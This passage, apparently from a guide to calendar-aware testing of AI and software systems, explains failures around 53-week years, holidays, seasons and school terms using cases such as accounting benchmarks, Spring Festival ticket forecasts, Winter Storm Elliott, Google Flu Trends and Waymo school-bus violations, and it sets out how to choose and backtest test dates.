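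The most recent rent year with 53 Mondays ran from 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025. It had an extra Monday because any 365-day year that starts on a Monday also ends on one. Citizens Advice's *Universal Credit exists in a different timezone* attributes the extra Monday to the leap year, but 29 February 2024 fell before that rent year began. *What is a 53 week year?*, from the housing association SNG, puts the next case in 2031, which a tester who checked only leap years would miss.

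The count also depends on when the year starts. According to an October 2024 answer in StreetGuide's *Universal Credit* (2024), the tax year from 6 April 2024 did not contain 53 Mondays, but the rent year from 1 April had 53 charging days. Both statements are correct, but a tenant needs the second to work out what to pay.

The government argues that weekly rent never fits a monthly budget, because some months contain four rent days and others five. Citizens Advice replies that those differences usually balance out over the year, but the gap left by a 53rd payment does not. The High Court upheld the formula in a case where the tenant was about £10 a year short, according to CPAG's *R (Caine) v Department for Work and Pensions*. The formula still used 52 weeks in November 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Rented Housing* (2025).

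Housing Benefit, an older benefit, does cover the extra week, according to Crawley Borough Council's *53 week rent year*. The shortfall therefore comes from the rule the government chose, which the software applies correctly, so the tester's job is to make sure that the people responsible know what the rule does in a 53-payment year.

### The 53-week retail year

Retailers often use a fiscal year of 52 whole weeks, so that every reporting period contains the same number of weekends. This is a day or two shorter than a calendar year, so they add a 53rd week every five or six years. Many US retailers end the year on the Saturday nearest 31 January. Under that rule, fiscal 2028 will run for 53 weeks, from 30 January 2028 to 3 February 2029.

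The extra week distorts comparisons of totals. If a shop sells the same amount every week, its annual sales total will rise by 1.9% in the 53-week year and fall by 1.9% in the next. The total for the final quarter will rise by 7.7%, because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Someone who reads the accounts can allow for this, but a forecasting model that receives only the totals doesn't have the information to distinguish the extra week from higher demand.

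Week numbers cause another error, which lasts throughout the following year. Thanksgiving falls in week 43 of fiscal 2028 but in week 42 of fiscal 2029. Suppose a fixed rule supplies a trained model with sales from the same fiscal week a year earlier as one input to its sales forecast. For Thanksgiving week in 2029, the model will receive sales from 12 to 18 November 2028, the week before Thanksgiving, and may underestimate sales.

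Looking back exactly 364 days would find the right week in this case but not in every year, because Thanksgiving can move by up to six days. A tester can print the start and end dates of both weeks next to each input and check that the same holidays fall in each week. The test should also cover the year after the 53-week year, when the week numbers no longer match.

This example comes from calendar arithmetic, not a reported incident. Few failures of trained models at fiscal year-ends appear to be documented, but they may not be rare, since companies have little reason to publish errors in their internal forecasts.

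### Language models and the monthly close

At the end of each month, accountants close the books. They check the company's records against its bank statements, assign income and costs to the right month, and settle the next month's starting balances. The cost on a bill that arrives in January may belong in December's accounts. Language models that do this work are trained on data, but the accounting software they use follows fixed rules.

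In 2025, Penrose Labs, a New York research team, built AccountingBench, which used a year of financial data from a real software company to compare AI models' work with a certified accountant's. The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first monthly close, but the models did worse as the months went on, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*.

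Errors can accumulate because each month starts from the balances of the last. If a model leaves out a $1,000 cost in January, the company's profit for the year to date stays $1,000 too high until someone corrects it. If the model makes the same error every month, profit will be $12,000 too high by the end of December. A test of a single month-end close would show only a $1,000 error.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, newer test that starts from a single accounting close. It gave nine models 160 tasks in ten simulated companies, each with its own accounts and files. Accountants wrote the tasks and the criteria for marking the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria.

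Complete answers were much less common. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model, although each model tried every task eight times. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 2.6% of tasks fully right on all eight attempts. About seven in ten failures by the top three models were reasoning errors, such as finding a discrepancy and then leaving it out of the final entry. For a company that wants to automate its close, the 2.6% is more informative than the 56.4%, because one wrong entry can make the accounts wrong.

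Scores have since risen. The top score on the leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5%, though the leaderboard now uses 100 tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

These results show that models make many mistakes in month-end work, but not that the month-end causes them. Every simulated company is at a month-end, so there are no ordinary days to compare with. DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested routine work and the monthly close separately. In April 2026 ERP News reported that models scored over 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but only about 50% on the monthly close. But the test had only 12 questions about the close, and they may simply have been harder.

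A company could get clearer evidence from its own books. It could give a model similar tasks from mid-month, an ordinary month-end and the fiscal year-end, with accountants matching them for difficulty. It should also have the model close several months in a row, once without correcting its balances and once with the balances corrected each month. The difference between the two runs would show how much of the year-end error came from earlier months and how much from the year-end work itself.

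## Failures of trained models on holidays and at changes of season

A trained model can receive the correct date and still make a bad prediction. The date identifies a holiday, but the model has to estimate from past examples how much people's behaviour will change, when the change will start and how long it will last.

### Why the correct date is not enough

Developers often mark holidays with a flag, an input that is 1 on a holiday and 0 on any other day. In *Modeling Holiday Effect on Retail Demand Forecasting*, Xu (2026) reviewed more than 40 studies, mostly of retail and energy demand, and warned that a flag can be too simple because the same holiday can have different effects in different years. In German electricity data that Xu cites, holidays with a fixed date had no distinct effect when they fell on a Sunday but a significant one on other days. A model needs examples of the holiday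 on several days of the week to learn this, and each year of data contains only one example.

Training adds to the problem because it usually adjusts a model to reduce the average error over all days, and ten holidays a year have little effect on that average. More examples don't guarantee success, since some traffic forecasting models do badly at weekends, which come 52 times a year.

Moving holidays also fall in different seasons over time. Ramadan began on 13 April in 2021 and on 1 March in 2025, so a model trained on data from 2021 to 2025 has no example of Ramadan in summer, when many homes run air conditioning. It may have learned the separate effects of Ramadan and hot weather, but not their combined effect.

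A holiday flag set only on the day itself misses the changes before and after it. Xu cites a study in which Chinese cigarette sales rose sharply before Lunar New Year and then dropped. Holidays close together can also affect each other. For example, US shoppers may spend less on Mother's Day when it comes soon after Easter, because they have just bought gifts and groceries.

### The 2026 Spring Festival test

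Spring Festival, the long Chinese holiday around Lunar New Year, poses several of these difficulties at once. Lunar New Year fell on 29 January in 2025 and on 17 February in 2026, so a model that used data from the same dates in 2025 to predict the 2026 holiday would have drawn on the wrong weeks.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, compared three ways of forecasting ticket sales over the festival. The team, from the travel company Trip.com, used daily sales records from January 2024 onward for one popular air route within China. Each method forecast sales for 1 to 23 February 2026, and the last nine of those days were the official holiday.

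The first method, TimesFM, extended the pattern of past sales. The second, Prophet, also had information about holidays. The third was an agent, a language model that can run other programs. It started from the TimesFM forecast, looked up the matching days of the 2025 festival and edited the forecast to match them.

The table gives the average percentage error of each method. The paper reports the last two columns, and the first follows from them.

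| Method | 14 days before the holiday | 9-day holiday | All 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 46% | 263% | 131% |
| Prophet | 36% | 156% | 83% |
| Agent | 16% | 33% | 22% |

With an average error of 263%, the TimesFM forecast was roughly three and a half times actual sales. Sales on this route collapse during the festival, but TimesFM kept its forecast at about the level of the weeks before. Prophet, which had only two earlier festivals to learn from, lowered its forecast by about the same amount throughout the holiday, which didn't match the depth of the drop. A planner who assumed that holidays increase travel would have done worse than TimesFM.

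The first column shows that the errors began before the holiday. In 2025, sales had already been falling in the week before the festival, so the agent made one set of changes for 9–14 February and another for the holiday. A tester who scored only the official holiday would have missed some of the errors.

The drop was foreseeable, because the dates were public years in advance and sales had fallen during both earlier festivals in the data. A backtest on the 2025 festival would probably have exposed the problem a year earlier.

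It is much less certain that the agent would do as well on other data. The test covers one route and one festival, and the paper reports a single result for each method, although language models can give different answers when they repeat a task. For the holiday, the agent copied the 2025 sales day by day. A fixed rule could have done the same, but the test did not include one, so the result is better evidence for using the previous festival's dates than for using an agent.

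A second test on the same route ran from 31 December 2025 to 5 May 2026 and included four holidays. The agent had the lowest error on all four, although its lead over Prophet was small (29% against 31%) at Qingming, a spring festival in early April. Over the whole period, Prophet's average error in tickets was slightly lower than the agent's. The published figures imply that the agent kept TimesFM's weaknesses on the 106 days outside the holidays, when its error was almost the same as TimesFM's and about a third larger than Prophet's.

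### Forecasts that stay too high after a sales peak

A holiday can also distort later forecasts. Many models rely heavily on recent sales, so a burst of holiday orders can look like a lasting rise in demand. The shop then orders stock it can't sell.

Wolff, Olivares and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition*, describe this problem at Amazon. Two of the company's neural-network forecasters, MQCNN and its successor MQT, stayed too high after promotions and holidays, although both received the dates of these events as inputs. The team built a model called SPADE to prevent this. It works in four steps:

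1. It uses the calendar of promotions and holidays to mark the peak days in past sales.
2. It replaces sales on those days with the last ordinary value before the peak. If a product sells 100 units a day and then 400 on each of two promotion days, this part of the model receives 100 for both.
3. A separate part estimates the size of coming peaks from earlier peaks.
4. It adds the two estimates together.

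The team trained the models on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on 2023, using hundreds of millions of sales series from several countries. After peaks, SPADE's error was 4.5% lower than MQT's across all products and 30% lower for the products most affected by the problem. Across all periods, the improvement was less than 1%, so the gain after peaks would be hard to notice from the overall score alone.

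The older models are an even better example of how averages can mislead. Replacing MQCNN with MQT improved the forecasts overall, since MQCNN's error was 18% higher. But it made the forecasts for the worst-affected products worse after peaks, when those products were most likely to be overstocked. MQT's error for them in those weeks was about 7% higher than MQCNN's.

The 30% figure covers only the worst cases in one year, so it needs some caution. If the team picked those products by MQT's errors, almost any other model would have looked better on them. The team also tested the idea on 555 Australian tourism series with artificial peaks. Errors after the peaks fell by 10% for MQT and 17% for MQCNN, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

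Amazon could have foreseen the problem, since it knows the dates of its own promotions. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) points out that marketing researchers have long separated ordinary sales from promotion effects, and by 2000 were estimating the dips in sales before and after promotions. Not every business needs to model peaks separately. *SPADE-S* (2025), which builds on the Amazon model, left out the part for peaks on one dataset because the holiday spikes there were less extreme.

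### A very cold Christmas weekend

Electricity grid operators forecast demand so that enough power stations are ready to run. On 23 and 24 December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to the eastern United States, and demand was much higher than most operators expected.

FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, examined 64 forecasts of peak demand in their joint *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Eight operators had made the forecasts one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many operators normally aim for about 3% or less.

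The largest of these operators, PJM, manages power for more than 65 million people. Its first forecast for 23 December was 14% too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. Its later forecasts for 23 and 24 December were each about 7% too low, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). PJM forecast a peak of 126,968 megawatts (MW) for 23 December, and the actual peak was 136,010 MW. For 24 December it forecast 121,723 MW, and the actual peak was 131,113 MW.

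Trained models and people both contributed to these errors. PJM combined several models trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and staff then adjusted the result. Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday in 2022, but the training data contained only three Christmases, none with a Saturday Christmas Eve. The data also contained no cold as severe as Elliott's.

In earlier years the models had tended to overestimate demand over the winter holidays, when schools and businesses close. PJM's staff had therefore improved their methods for correcting forecasts downwards. When demand came in below the forecast on 23 December, they concluded that the holiday was reducing it and would do so again the next day. Their final forecast for 24 December was about 2,300 MW lower than the preliminary one. But the temperature was falling fast, and demand climbed steeply later that day. Even the lowest demand on 24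 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

A correction that works on mild holidays can fail on a very cold one. Offices may be empty, but people are at home with the heating on. Many American homes use heat pumps, which are supplemented by much less efficient electric heaters in severe cold, so electricity demand rises faster as the temperature drops.

Some operators reran their demand forecasts after the storm with corrected temperatures, and the results were still inaccurate, so the wrong weather forecast doesn't fully explain the errors. FERC and NERC suggest that the models lacked past examples of very cold holiday weekends, but they also mention population growth and other changes in demand. They don't estimate how much each contributed.

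Some of this was foreseeable. The date of Christmas was known, and on 14 December, nine days before the worst of the storm, the National Weather Service warned of severe cold. Although nobody could have included this particular storm in a test plan a year earlier, a tester could have searched the training data for very cold holidays, found almost none and concluded that the model was untested in those conditions. The tester could also have given the model the same severe winter temperature for an ordinary Saturday and for Christmas Eve, then asked PJM's forecasters whether the difference between the two forecasts was believable.

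LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper, two utilities that added a margin for forecast error, had the lowest errors on 24 December. This kind of margin is a crude fixed rule, but it doesn't require an earlier example of the same weather on the same holiday.

Failures and delays at power stations were a bigger cause of the emergency than the forecast errors. They left PJM without about 47,000 MW on the morning of 24 December, while its peak forecasts were about 9,000 MW too low. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but other operators had to cut more than 5,400 MW in total, the largest controlled cut on record in the eastern grid.

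PJM's error exceeded the 3% target on only one day from 1 to 23 December, so its ordinary accuracy gave little warning. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that average error was "wholly inappropriate" as a measure of these forecasts, because the large misses cause the harm.

### Google Flu Trends

A model can also learn the season instead of what its developers intended. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, while Google could count searches within a day.

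Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's flu figures and combined the 45 that matched best. Many things besides flu rise every winter, so with 50 million candidates and only a few winters of data, some searches were bound to match for the wrong reason. Searches about high school basketball, a winter sport in the United States, matched well enough to reach the top 100. The final 45 did not include them, but searches about colds and other winter illnesses are harder to separate from flu.

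The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic exposed this weakness because it began to spread in spring. Google's estimates were too low, and the company revised the model that autumn. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) called the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector".

Lazer and colleagues found that the revised model instead overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points. A simple model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 points, so Google's estimates would have been more accurate over this period without search data.

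Not all of these later errors were seasonal. News coverage of flu may have prompted healthy people to search for it, and Google had changed its search engine in ways that could increase searches about illness. Google's engineers could have anticipated the winter pattern and the changes to their own search engine, but not the start of a pandemic or most surges in news coverage.

A tester can check for this kind of mistake by building a baseline model that receives only the week of the year. If the full model is barely more accurate than the baseline, it may have learned little except the season. The most useful test years are those when flu peaked unusually early or late, because a model that tracks only the season will predict the peak at its usual time.

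### Medical models in and out of season

Few published evaluations of medical models appear to report accuracy by season. This is a serious gap because a model can become much less useful in summer even if it still recognises the disease just as well.

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who don't. In January, 20% of the patients have flu, and in July only 2% do. For every 1,000 patients, the results would be:

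| Month | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| July | 16 | 98 | 14% |

This is label shift, since only the share of patients with flu has changed. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in January would be wrong to trust them in July.

Some models report a probability instead of an alarm. If 8% of patients have flu over the whole year, a well-fitted model with no information about the season would give each of the patients described above a 41% chance of flu. That estimate is too low in January and far too high in July, but the errors may roughly cancel in a test that covers the whole year. In practice, the false alarm rate may also change with the season, because other winter viruses cause similar symptoms.

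One remedy is to give the model an estimate of how common the disease currently is. Fine, Nizet and Mandl (2011) tried this for strep throat, a bacterial infection that is also seasonal. A standard symptom score became more accurate when they combined it with the share of recent local tests that were positive. This may work better than giving a model the month, because an outbreak can come early or late. A hospital can check whether a model needs such a remedy by calculating the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of alarms that are correct separately for each season.

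### School buses and the start of term

Seasonal changes also affect machines that move through public places. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin repeatedly failed to stop.

The Austin ISD, which runs the city's public schools, wrote to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to report 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September.

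Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates had dealt with the problem, but the district then recorded five more violations. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), the district asked Waymo on 20 November to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

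Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, after installing the new software by 17 November. The company said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* that a software issue had contributed to the incidents, that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, and that nobody had been injured. The software issue could have been a trained model misreading the scene or a flawed fixed rule about when to drive on. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the cause.

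The violations in Austin date from the first week of classes, which makes it tempting to blame the start of term. But the number of violations depends on two things:

violations = encounters with stopped school buses × share of encounters that the car handles wrongly

The cars meet more school buses once term starts. If they mishandled the same share of these encounters in September as in July, they were no worse at handling school buses. Evidence that the new term caused the failures would have to include a rise in that share.

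The evidence suggests that the fault already existed and the school term only exposed it. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), which points to a problem before the summer holidays. Austin's count also depended on when the district looked, because it reviewed its bus videos only after the incident in Atlanta. Waymo had opened its Austin service to the public in March, so this was also the first autumn term with paying passengers. A smaller seasonal effect, for example from darker mornings, can't be ruled out without the number of encounters.

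Setting a Waymo car's clock to September would probably not have revealed the fault, because it doesn't seem to depend on the date. Testers needed a stopped school bus, which they could have staged on a closed road in July. School calendars are public, so Waymo could have scheduled this test well before classes began.

The same equation helps in judging whether the update worked. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had identified at least three violations after 17 November. The district's total rose from 20 on 11 December to 23 by 23 January, or about one new violation every two weeks. That is well below the earlier rate, but the period included the winter holidays, when there would have been fewer new violations even if the update had done nothing.

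In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the update may have been much longer than the period before it.

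Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and police don't necessarily issue a citation for every violation. A better measure would be the number of mistakes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, before and after the update. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company is probably in the best position to calculate it.

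## Choosing which dates to test

Few teams can test a system on every date that might cause trouble, so evaluators need a list of candidate dates and a way to choose among them. Suppose a grocery chain with shops in England and Scotland uses a trained model to order stock and a language model as a customer-service agent that answers questions, arranges refunds and books deliveries.

### Building the list

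The evaluator starts by gathering dates of every kind for each region where the chain operates. For 2027 and early 2028, the list might begin like this:

| Kind of date | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed holiday | Christmas Day, a Saturday in 2027, so the days off work move to 27 and 28 December | Government holiday lists |
| Moving holiday | Eid al-Fitr, 9 or 10 March, depending on the moon | Religious authorities |
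| Clock change | 28 March and 31 October | Clock laws and the time zone database |
| Leap day | 29 February 2028 | Any calendar |
| School term | Start of the school year, in August in Scotland and September in England | Local councils |
| Pay or tax date | Last working day of each month | Large employers and the tax authority |
| Sales event | Black Friday, 26 November | The marketing department |
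| Season | First hot weekend, with no exact date | Past weather records |
| New rule | A change to food labelling | The legal department |

Public holidays may be a small part of the full list of dates to test. *GLIDE* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model at the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan that uses a list of 123 events. Only 19 are public holidays, while 58 come from university calendars, presumably because orders near a campus fall when the students leave.

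National lists also leave out many local holidays. For 2022 to 2024, *A Multi-Source Sensor Dataset for Spain* counts 26 national holiday dates and 83 regional ones. The software package that supplied them doesn't include town holidays, so an evaluator would have to look those up separately. *Global holiday datasets for understanding seasonal human mobility and population dynamics* covers public and school holidays around the world from 2010 to 2019, which helps with backtests but not with planning next year's tests.

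The name of a holiday doesn't show whether people have the day off. In 2026, Slovakia kept 15 September as a public holiday but made it a working day, according to Rádio RSI English's *September 15 Public Holiday to Bring Repeat of May 8 Arrangements*. A rule that treated every public holiday as a day off would have been wrong. The list therefore needs separate columns for whether offices, schools and shops are open. For the grocery chain, Easter Sunday needs two entries, because large shops must close in England but may open in Scotland.

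### Event windows and collisions

Each date then needs an event window, which runs from the first day when sales clearly differ from normal to the last. To find it, the evaluator can line up sales from past occurrences and compare each day with ordinary days of the same weekday. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lift Out, Kick In*, built a forecasting model that allows for effects both before and after an event. The model had a lower average error than 18 alternatives on all five datasets, although this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of allowing for those effects.

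Demand can rise in one part of a window and fall in another. According to *EventCast* (2026), which describes an online retailer's event records, shoppers typically buy more before Eid and much less during it. The tester should therefore score the two periods separately. Meituan's list divides every event into five phases, from run-up to recovery. For example, if a rainstorm falls on 12 July, the run-up is 11 July, when people have seen the forecast.

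The right window may also depend on the system. Christmas might disrupt the chain's food orders for ten days, while customers ask the agent about returning presents until late January.

Some ordinary weeks belong on the list too, because a correction for holidays can make results worse on other days. *ReasonCast* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model reasons about events. When regular patterns already explained demand well, applying this reasoning all the time raised the error from 7.91% to 9.59%.

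A spreadsheet can find events whose windows overlap by comparing their start and end dates. In 2027, Britain's clocks go forward on Easter Sunday. Mothering Sunday is on 7 March, just before Eid, so the ordering model will have to predict two shopping peaks at once.

Severe weather is seasonal but has no fixed date, so the evaluator has to add it to the tests by hand. One way is to pair each major holiday with the most severe weather likely at that time of year, such as the cold that disrupted PJM's forecasts at Christmas 2022. Overlapping events also make test results harder to interpret. Meituan's test period for the Dragon Boat holiday included a rainstorm, so its score reflects both events.

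### Keeping the list up to date

On 5 October 2026, bdnews24.com's *Offices open Saturday before five-day Puja holiday* (2026) reported that Bangladesh's government had added a day off on 22 October for the Hindu festival Durga Puja. To make up for it, offices had to open on Saturday 17 October, normally part of the weekend, according to Prothom Alo's *5-day Durga Puja holiday; offices to remain open on preceding Saturday* (2026). Someone who added only the new holiday to their test dates would have missed the working Saturday, which came 12 days after the report.

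Each entry should therefore name the person who keeps it up to date, the official source, and the dates of the last and next checks. The team also needs to compare how much notice it is likely to get with how long a response would take. If retraining and approving the ordering model takes three weeks, 12 days' notice leaves time only for a manual correction.

Some calendar changes stay undecided for months. In July 2026 the US House of Representatives voted to make summer time permanent, but the bill stalled in the Senate, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Clocks are still falling back despite Trump's daylight saving push*. Unless the law changes, most Americans will put their clocks forward on 14 March 2027. A company with US customers should list both outcomes and set a date for choosing which to prepare for.

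Following the time zone database isn't enough, because its maintainers may wait for a law before entering an announced change, as *Canada legislative summary as of 2026-04-22* shows for Alberta. The maintainers' own announcements are still worth reading because they can reveal changes the team would otherwise miss. For example, IANA (2026) included Morocco's move to permanent UTC on 20 September in the same release as Alberta's change.

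### Two ways to choose from the list

One approach is to test at least one date of every kind. This requires no estimate of risk, so it can catch failures that nobody expected. Before Azure's leap-day failure in 2012, its engineers might reasonably have thought such a failure very unlikely, so if they had chosen test dates by risk, they could have left out February 29.

The weakness of this approach is that it gives a quiet bank holiday as much attention as Christmas. One date may also be a poor stand-in for others of its kind. Easter always falls in spring, so a test on Easter is little evidence of how a system will perform during a summer Ramadan.

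The alternative is to rank dates by the harm the team expects:

expected harm = chance of failure × people affected if it fails × harm per person

This directs effort to the dates that seem to matter most. It also makes the team write down its assumptions, so others can challenge them. The table shows how the grocery chain might rank six dates, where all the estimates and the allergen rule are invented.

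| Date | Possible failure | Chance | People affected | Harm per person | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas week 2027 | Model orders too little fresh food | 10% | 400,000 | £4 | £160,000 |
| New allergen rule, 1 October 2027 | Agent gives outdated allergy advice | 10% | 50 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Eid al-Fitr, 9 or 10 March 2027 | Model misses the rise in demand | 50% | 30,000 | £6 | £90,000 |
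| Easter Sunday, 28 March 2027 | Agent says closed English shops are open | 25% | 20,000 | £5 | £25,000 |
| Leap day, 29 February 2028 | Refund tool can't calculate a deadline | 5% | 15,000 | £4 | £3,000 |
| Clocks go back, 31 October 2027 | Booking tool shows delivery times an hour wrong | 5% | 10,000 | £5 | £2,500 |

The trained ordering model would cause the Christmas and Eid failures, and fixed rules in the agent's tools would cause the leap-day and clock-change failures. On Easter Sunday or after the allergen change, the language model might give a wrong answer by itself or repeat one from an outdated file, so the team would have to test both possibilities.

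### How far to trust the ranking

The chance of failure is usually the least certain number in the table. Suppose the ordering model has worked well for five Christmases in a row. A model with a 45% chance of failing each Christmas would still do that about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%). The team's guess of 10% could therefore be far too low, and at 45% the expected harm would be £720,000. At 5%, it would be £80,000 and Christmas would drop to third place.

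Guesses about events can also mislead. At Meituan, a language model guessed how strongly each event would affect orders in different types of neighbourhood, and the forecasting system used these scores to correct its predictions. In the main test city, the corrections reduced forecast error by 7.3% over the Labour Day holiday but increased it by 0.7% at Qixi, a festival similar to Valentine's Day. Sheng and colleagues think the Qixi score was probably too high. They could discover this because they had thousands of forecasts to check, but a guess about the chance of failure is harder to check when the event happens once a year.

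Before refining a guess, the team can check whether a better one would change its decision. If the refund tool were certain to fail on leap day, expected harm would be £60,000, still less than the estimate for Eid. The team can therefore leave leap day near the bottom of the list without settling whether its chance of failure is 5% or 20%. The team also needs the other two estimates. A statistical measure of how unusual a day's data looks cannot replace them, because a large change may do little harm.

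Multiplying the three numbers can also give a few serious injuries the same score as many small inconveniences. The chain may not accept that trade-off for allergic reactions, and could test any date on which a failure might seriously injure someone, whatever the date's rank.

For most teams, combining the two approaches makes sense. The leap-day test might take an hour, so its low rank is little reason to skip it. The six dates in the table also leave out school terms, paydays, sales events and hot weather. The chain could run one quick test for every kind of date, then use the ranking to decide where to spend days on a detailed backtest.

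### When events are missing from the calendar

A forecasting model may use a calendar of events as an input. If the evaluator copies the test dates from that calendar, any event missing from it will be missing from both the model's input and the tests. It is safer to build the test list separately and then compare it with the calendar.

*Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* measured how its forecasting model's accuracy changed as a growing share of events was removed from the model's calendar. The test used daily sales of 50 Walmart products. The error is weighted by sales, with 1.0 meaning 100%, and the spread is the standard deviation across products.

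| Events removed | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| All | 1.24 | 0.59 |

The spread shows how much the products differ. Dividing it by the square root of 50, or about 7, estimates the uncertainty in an average of 50 products. That uncertainty is roughly 0.02 with the full calendar, 0.03 with half the events and 0.08 with none. The rise of 0.03 with half the events removed could easily be chance, but the rise of 0.21 with all of them removed is much more likely to be real. The spread also more than tripled, which suggests that some products suffered far more than the average.

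Comparing each product's error before and after the removal would be more precise, but the paper doesn't include those differences. In a second test in the same paper, removing up to 70% of event labels barely changed the average error. So there is fairly good evidence that this model's forecasts get worse without a calendar, but not that they get worse when half of it is missing.

The result may also understate the danger of missing a major holiday. The forecasts covered 25 April to 22 May 2016, which included neither Thanksgiving nor Christmas. In an artificial example with one missing event, the model missed the sales spike completely, while its estimate of ordinary sales barely changed.

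Meituan's results suggest that a longer list helps, although the published averages seem to show the opposite. Corrections using an older list of 27 events reduced error by 4.4% across four holidays, compared with 4.0% for the full list of 123. But each figure covers only the forecasts that the list affected, and the older list affected about a fifth fewer. If the forecasts that only the full list affected had errors of similar size, the older list would have reduced error by about 3.5% across the full list's forecasts. A fair comparison has to score both lists on the same forecasts.

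### Does calendar testing need its own category?

These tests arguably already have names. Scoring a model separately on holidays is subgroup testing, which measures performance on parts of the data, such as age groups. Setting a clock to 29 February is boundary testing, in which programmers try values at the limits of what their code should handle.

The sceptic is mostly right about the methods. *ReasonCast* reports separate scores for holidays and large sales, which is subgroup testing, and an ordinary software test could have caught the Azure bug. Subgroup testing may be enough for weekends, which provide plenty of data.

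Both methods leave gaps for rarer dates. A shop with data from only a few Christmases can't collect more, whereas a hospital with too few patients over 80 in its test data often can. Many products in a large shop have had fewer than three promotions, according to *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing*. Scoring past holidays also won't reveal a wrong date in next year's holiday table.

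Software tests can find that wrong date, but they usually need a known correct answer, which exists for a refund deadline but not for next Christmas's stock order. The specification may also be the problem. Universal Credit's calculator followed the regulations, so it would have passed a test against them even though claimants were losing money.

Calendar failures also tend to affect many people at once, which an error rate doesn't show. Suppose the grocery chain's agent makes 3,650 mistakes a year. Staff would have ten to correct each day if the mistakes were spread evenly, but if they all happen on Easter Sunday, some customers may wait weeks for help. Testers need to consider how many mistakes staff can correct in a day as well as how many the agent makes in a year.

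If calendar tests become a separate category, teams may duplicate tests they already run, or treat a completed calendar checklist as proof that the system is safe. The grocery chain doesn't need a new testing department, but someone has to be responsible for the list and make sure that both the model testers and the software testers use it. If someone already does this, it matters little what the company calls the tests.

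## Testing on past holidays and seasons

Once an evaluator has a list of dates, a backtest can show how a forecasting model would have performed the previous times they came around. It mainly tests the trained model, and it covers fixed rules only if the evaluator also runs the code that prepares the model's inputs, such as the holiday table.

### Running a backtest

Suppose the grocery chain has to order its Christmas food by 12 December each year. A test of its ordering model on Christmas 2025 would go as follows:

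1. Fix the forecast date at 12 December 2025.
2. Hide everything the chain learned after that date, and train the model on the rest.
3. Forecast every day of the event window, for example from 18 December to 2 January.
4. Compare the forecasts with actual sales, scoring the run-up, the holiday and the days afterwards separately.
5. Forecast some ordinary weeks in the same way and equally far ahead.
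6. Score a simple rule, such as repeating last year's sales, on all the same days.
7. Repeat the test for Christmas 2024, Christmas 2023 and so on.

Forecasts for ordinary days have to be made as far in advance as those for holidays, because forecasts usually get worse further ahead. If the model predicts Christmas three weeks in advance but ordinary days only one day in advance, Christmas will look harder to predict than it is.

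For a holiday whose date changes each year, last year's value should come from the same day relative to the holiday. For Good Friday 2026, the rule would use sales from Good Friday 2025. Matching by calendar date would use sales from the wrong week, both for Good Friday and for the 2026 Spring Festival.

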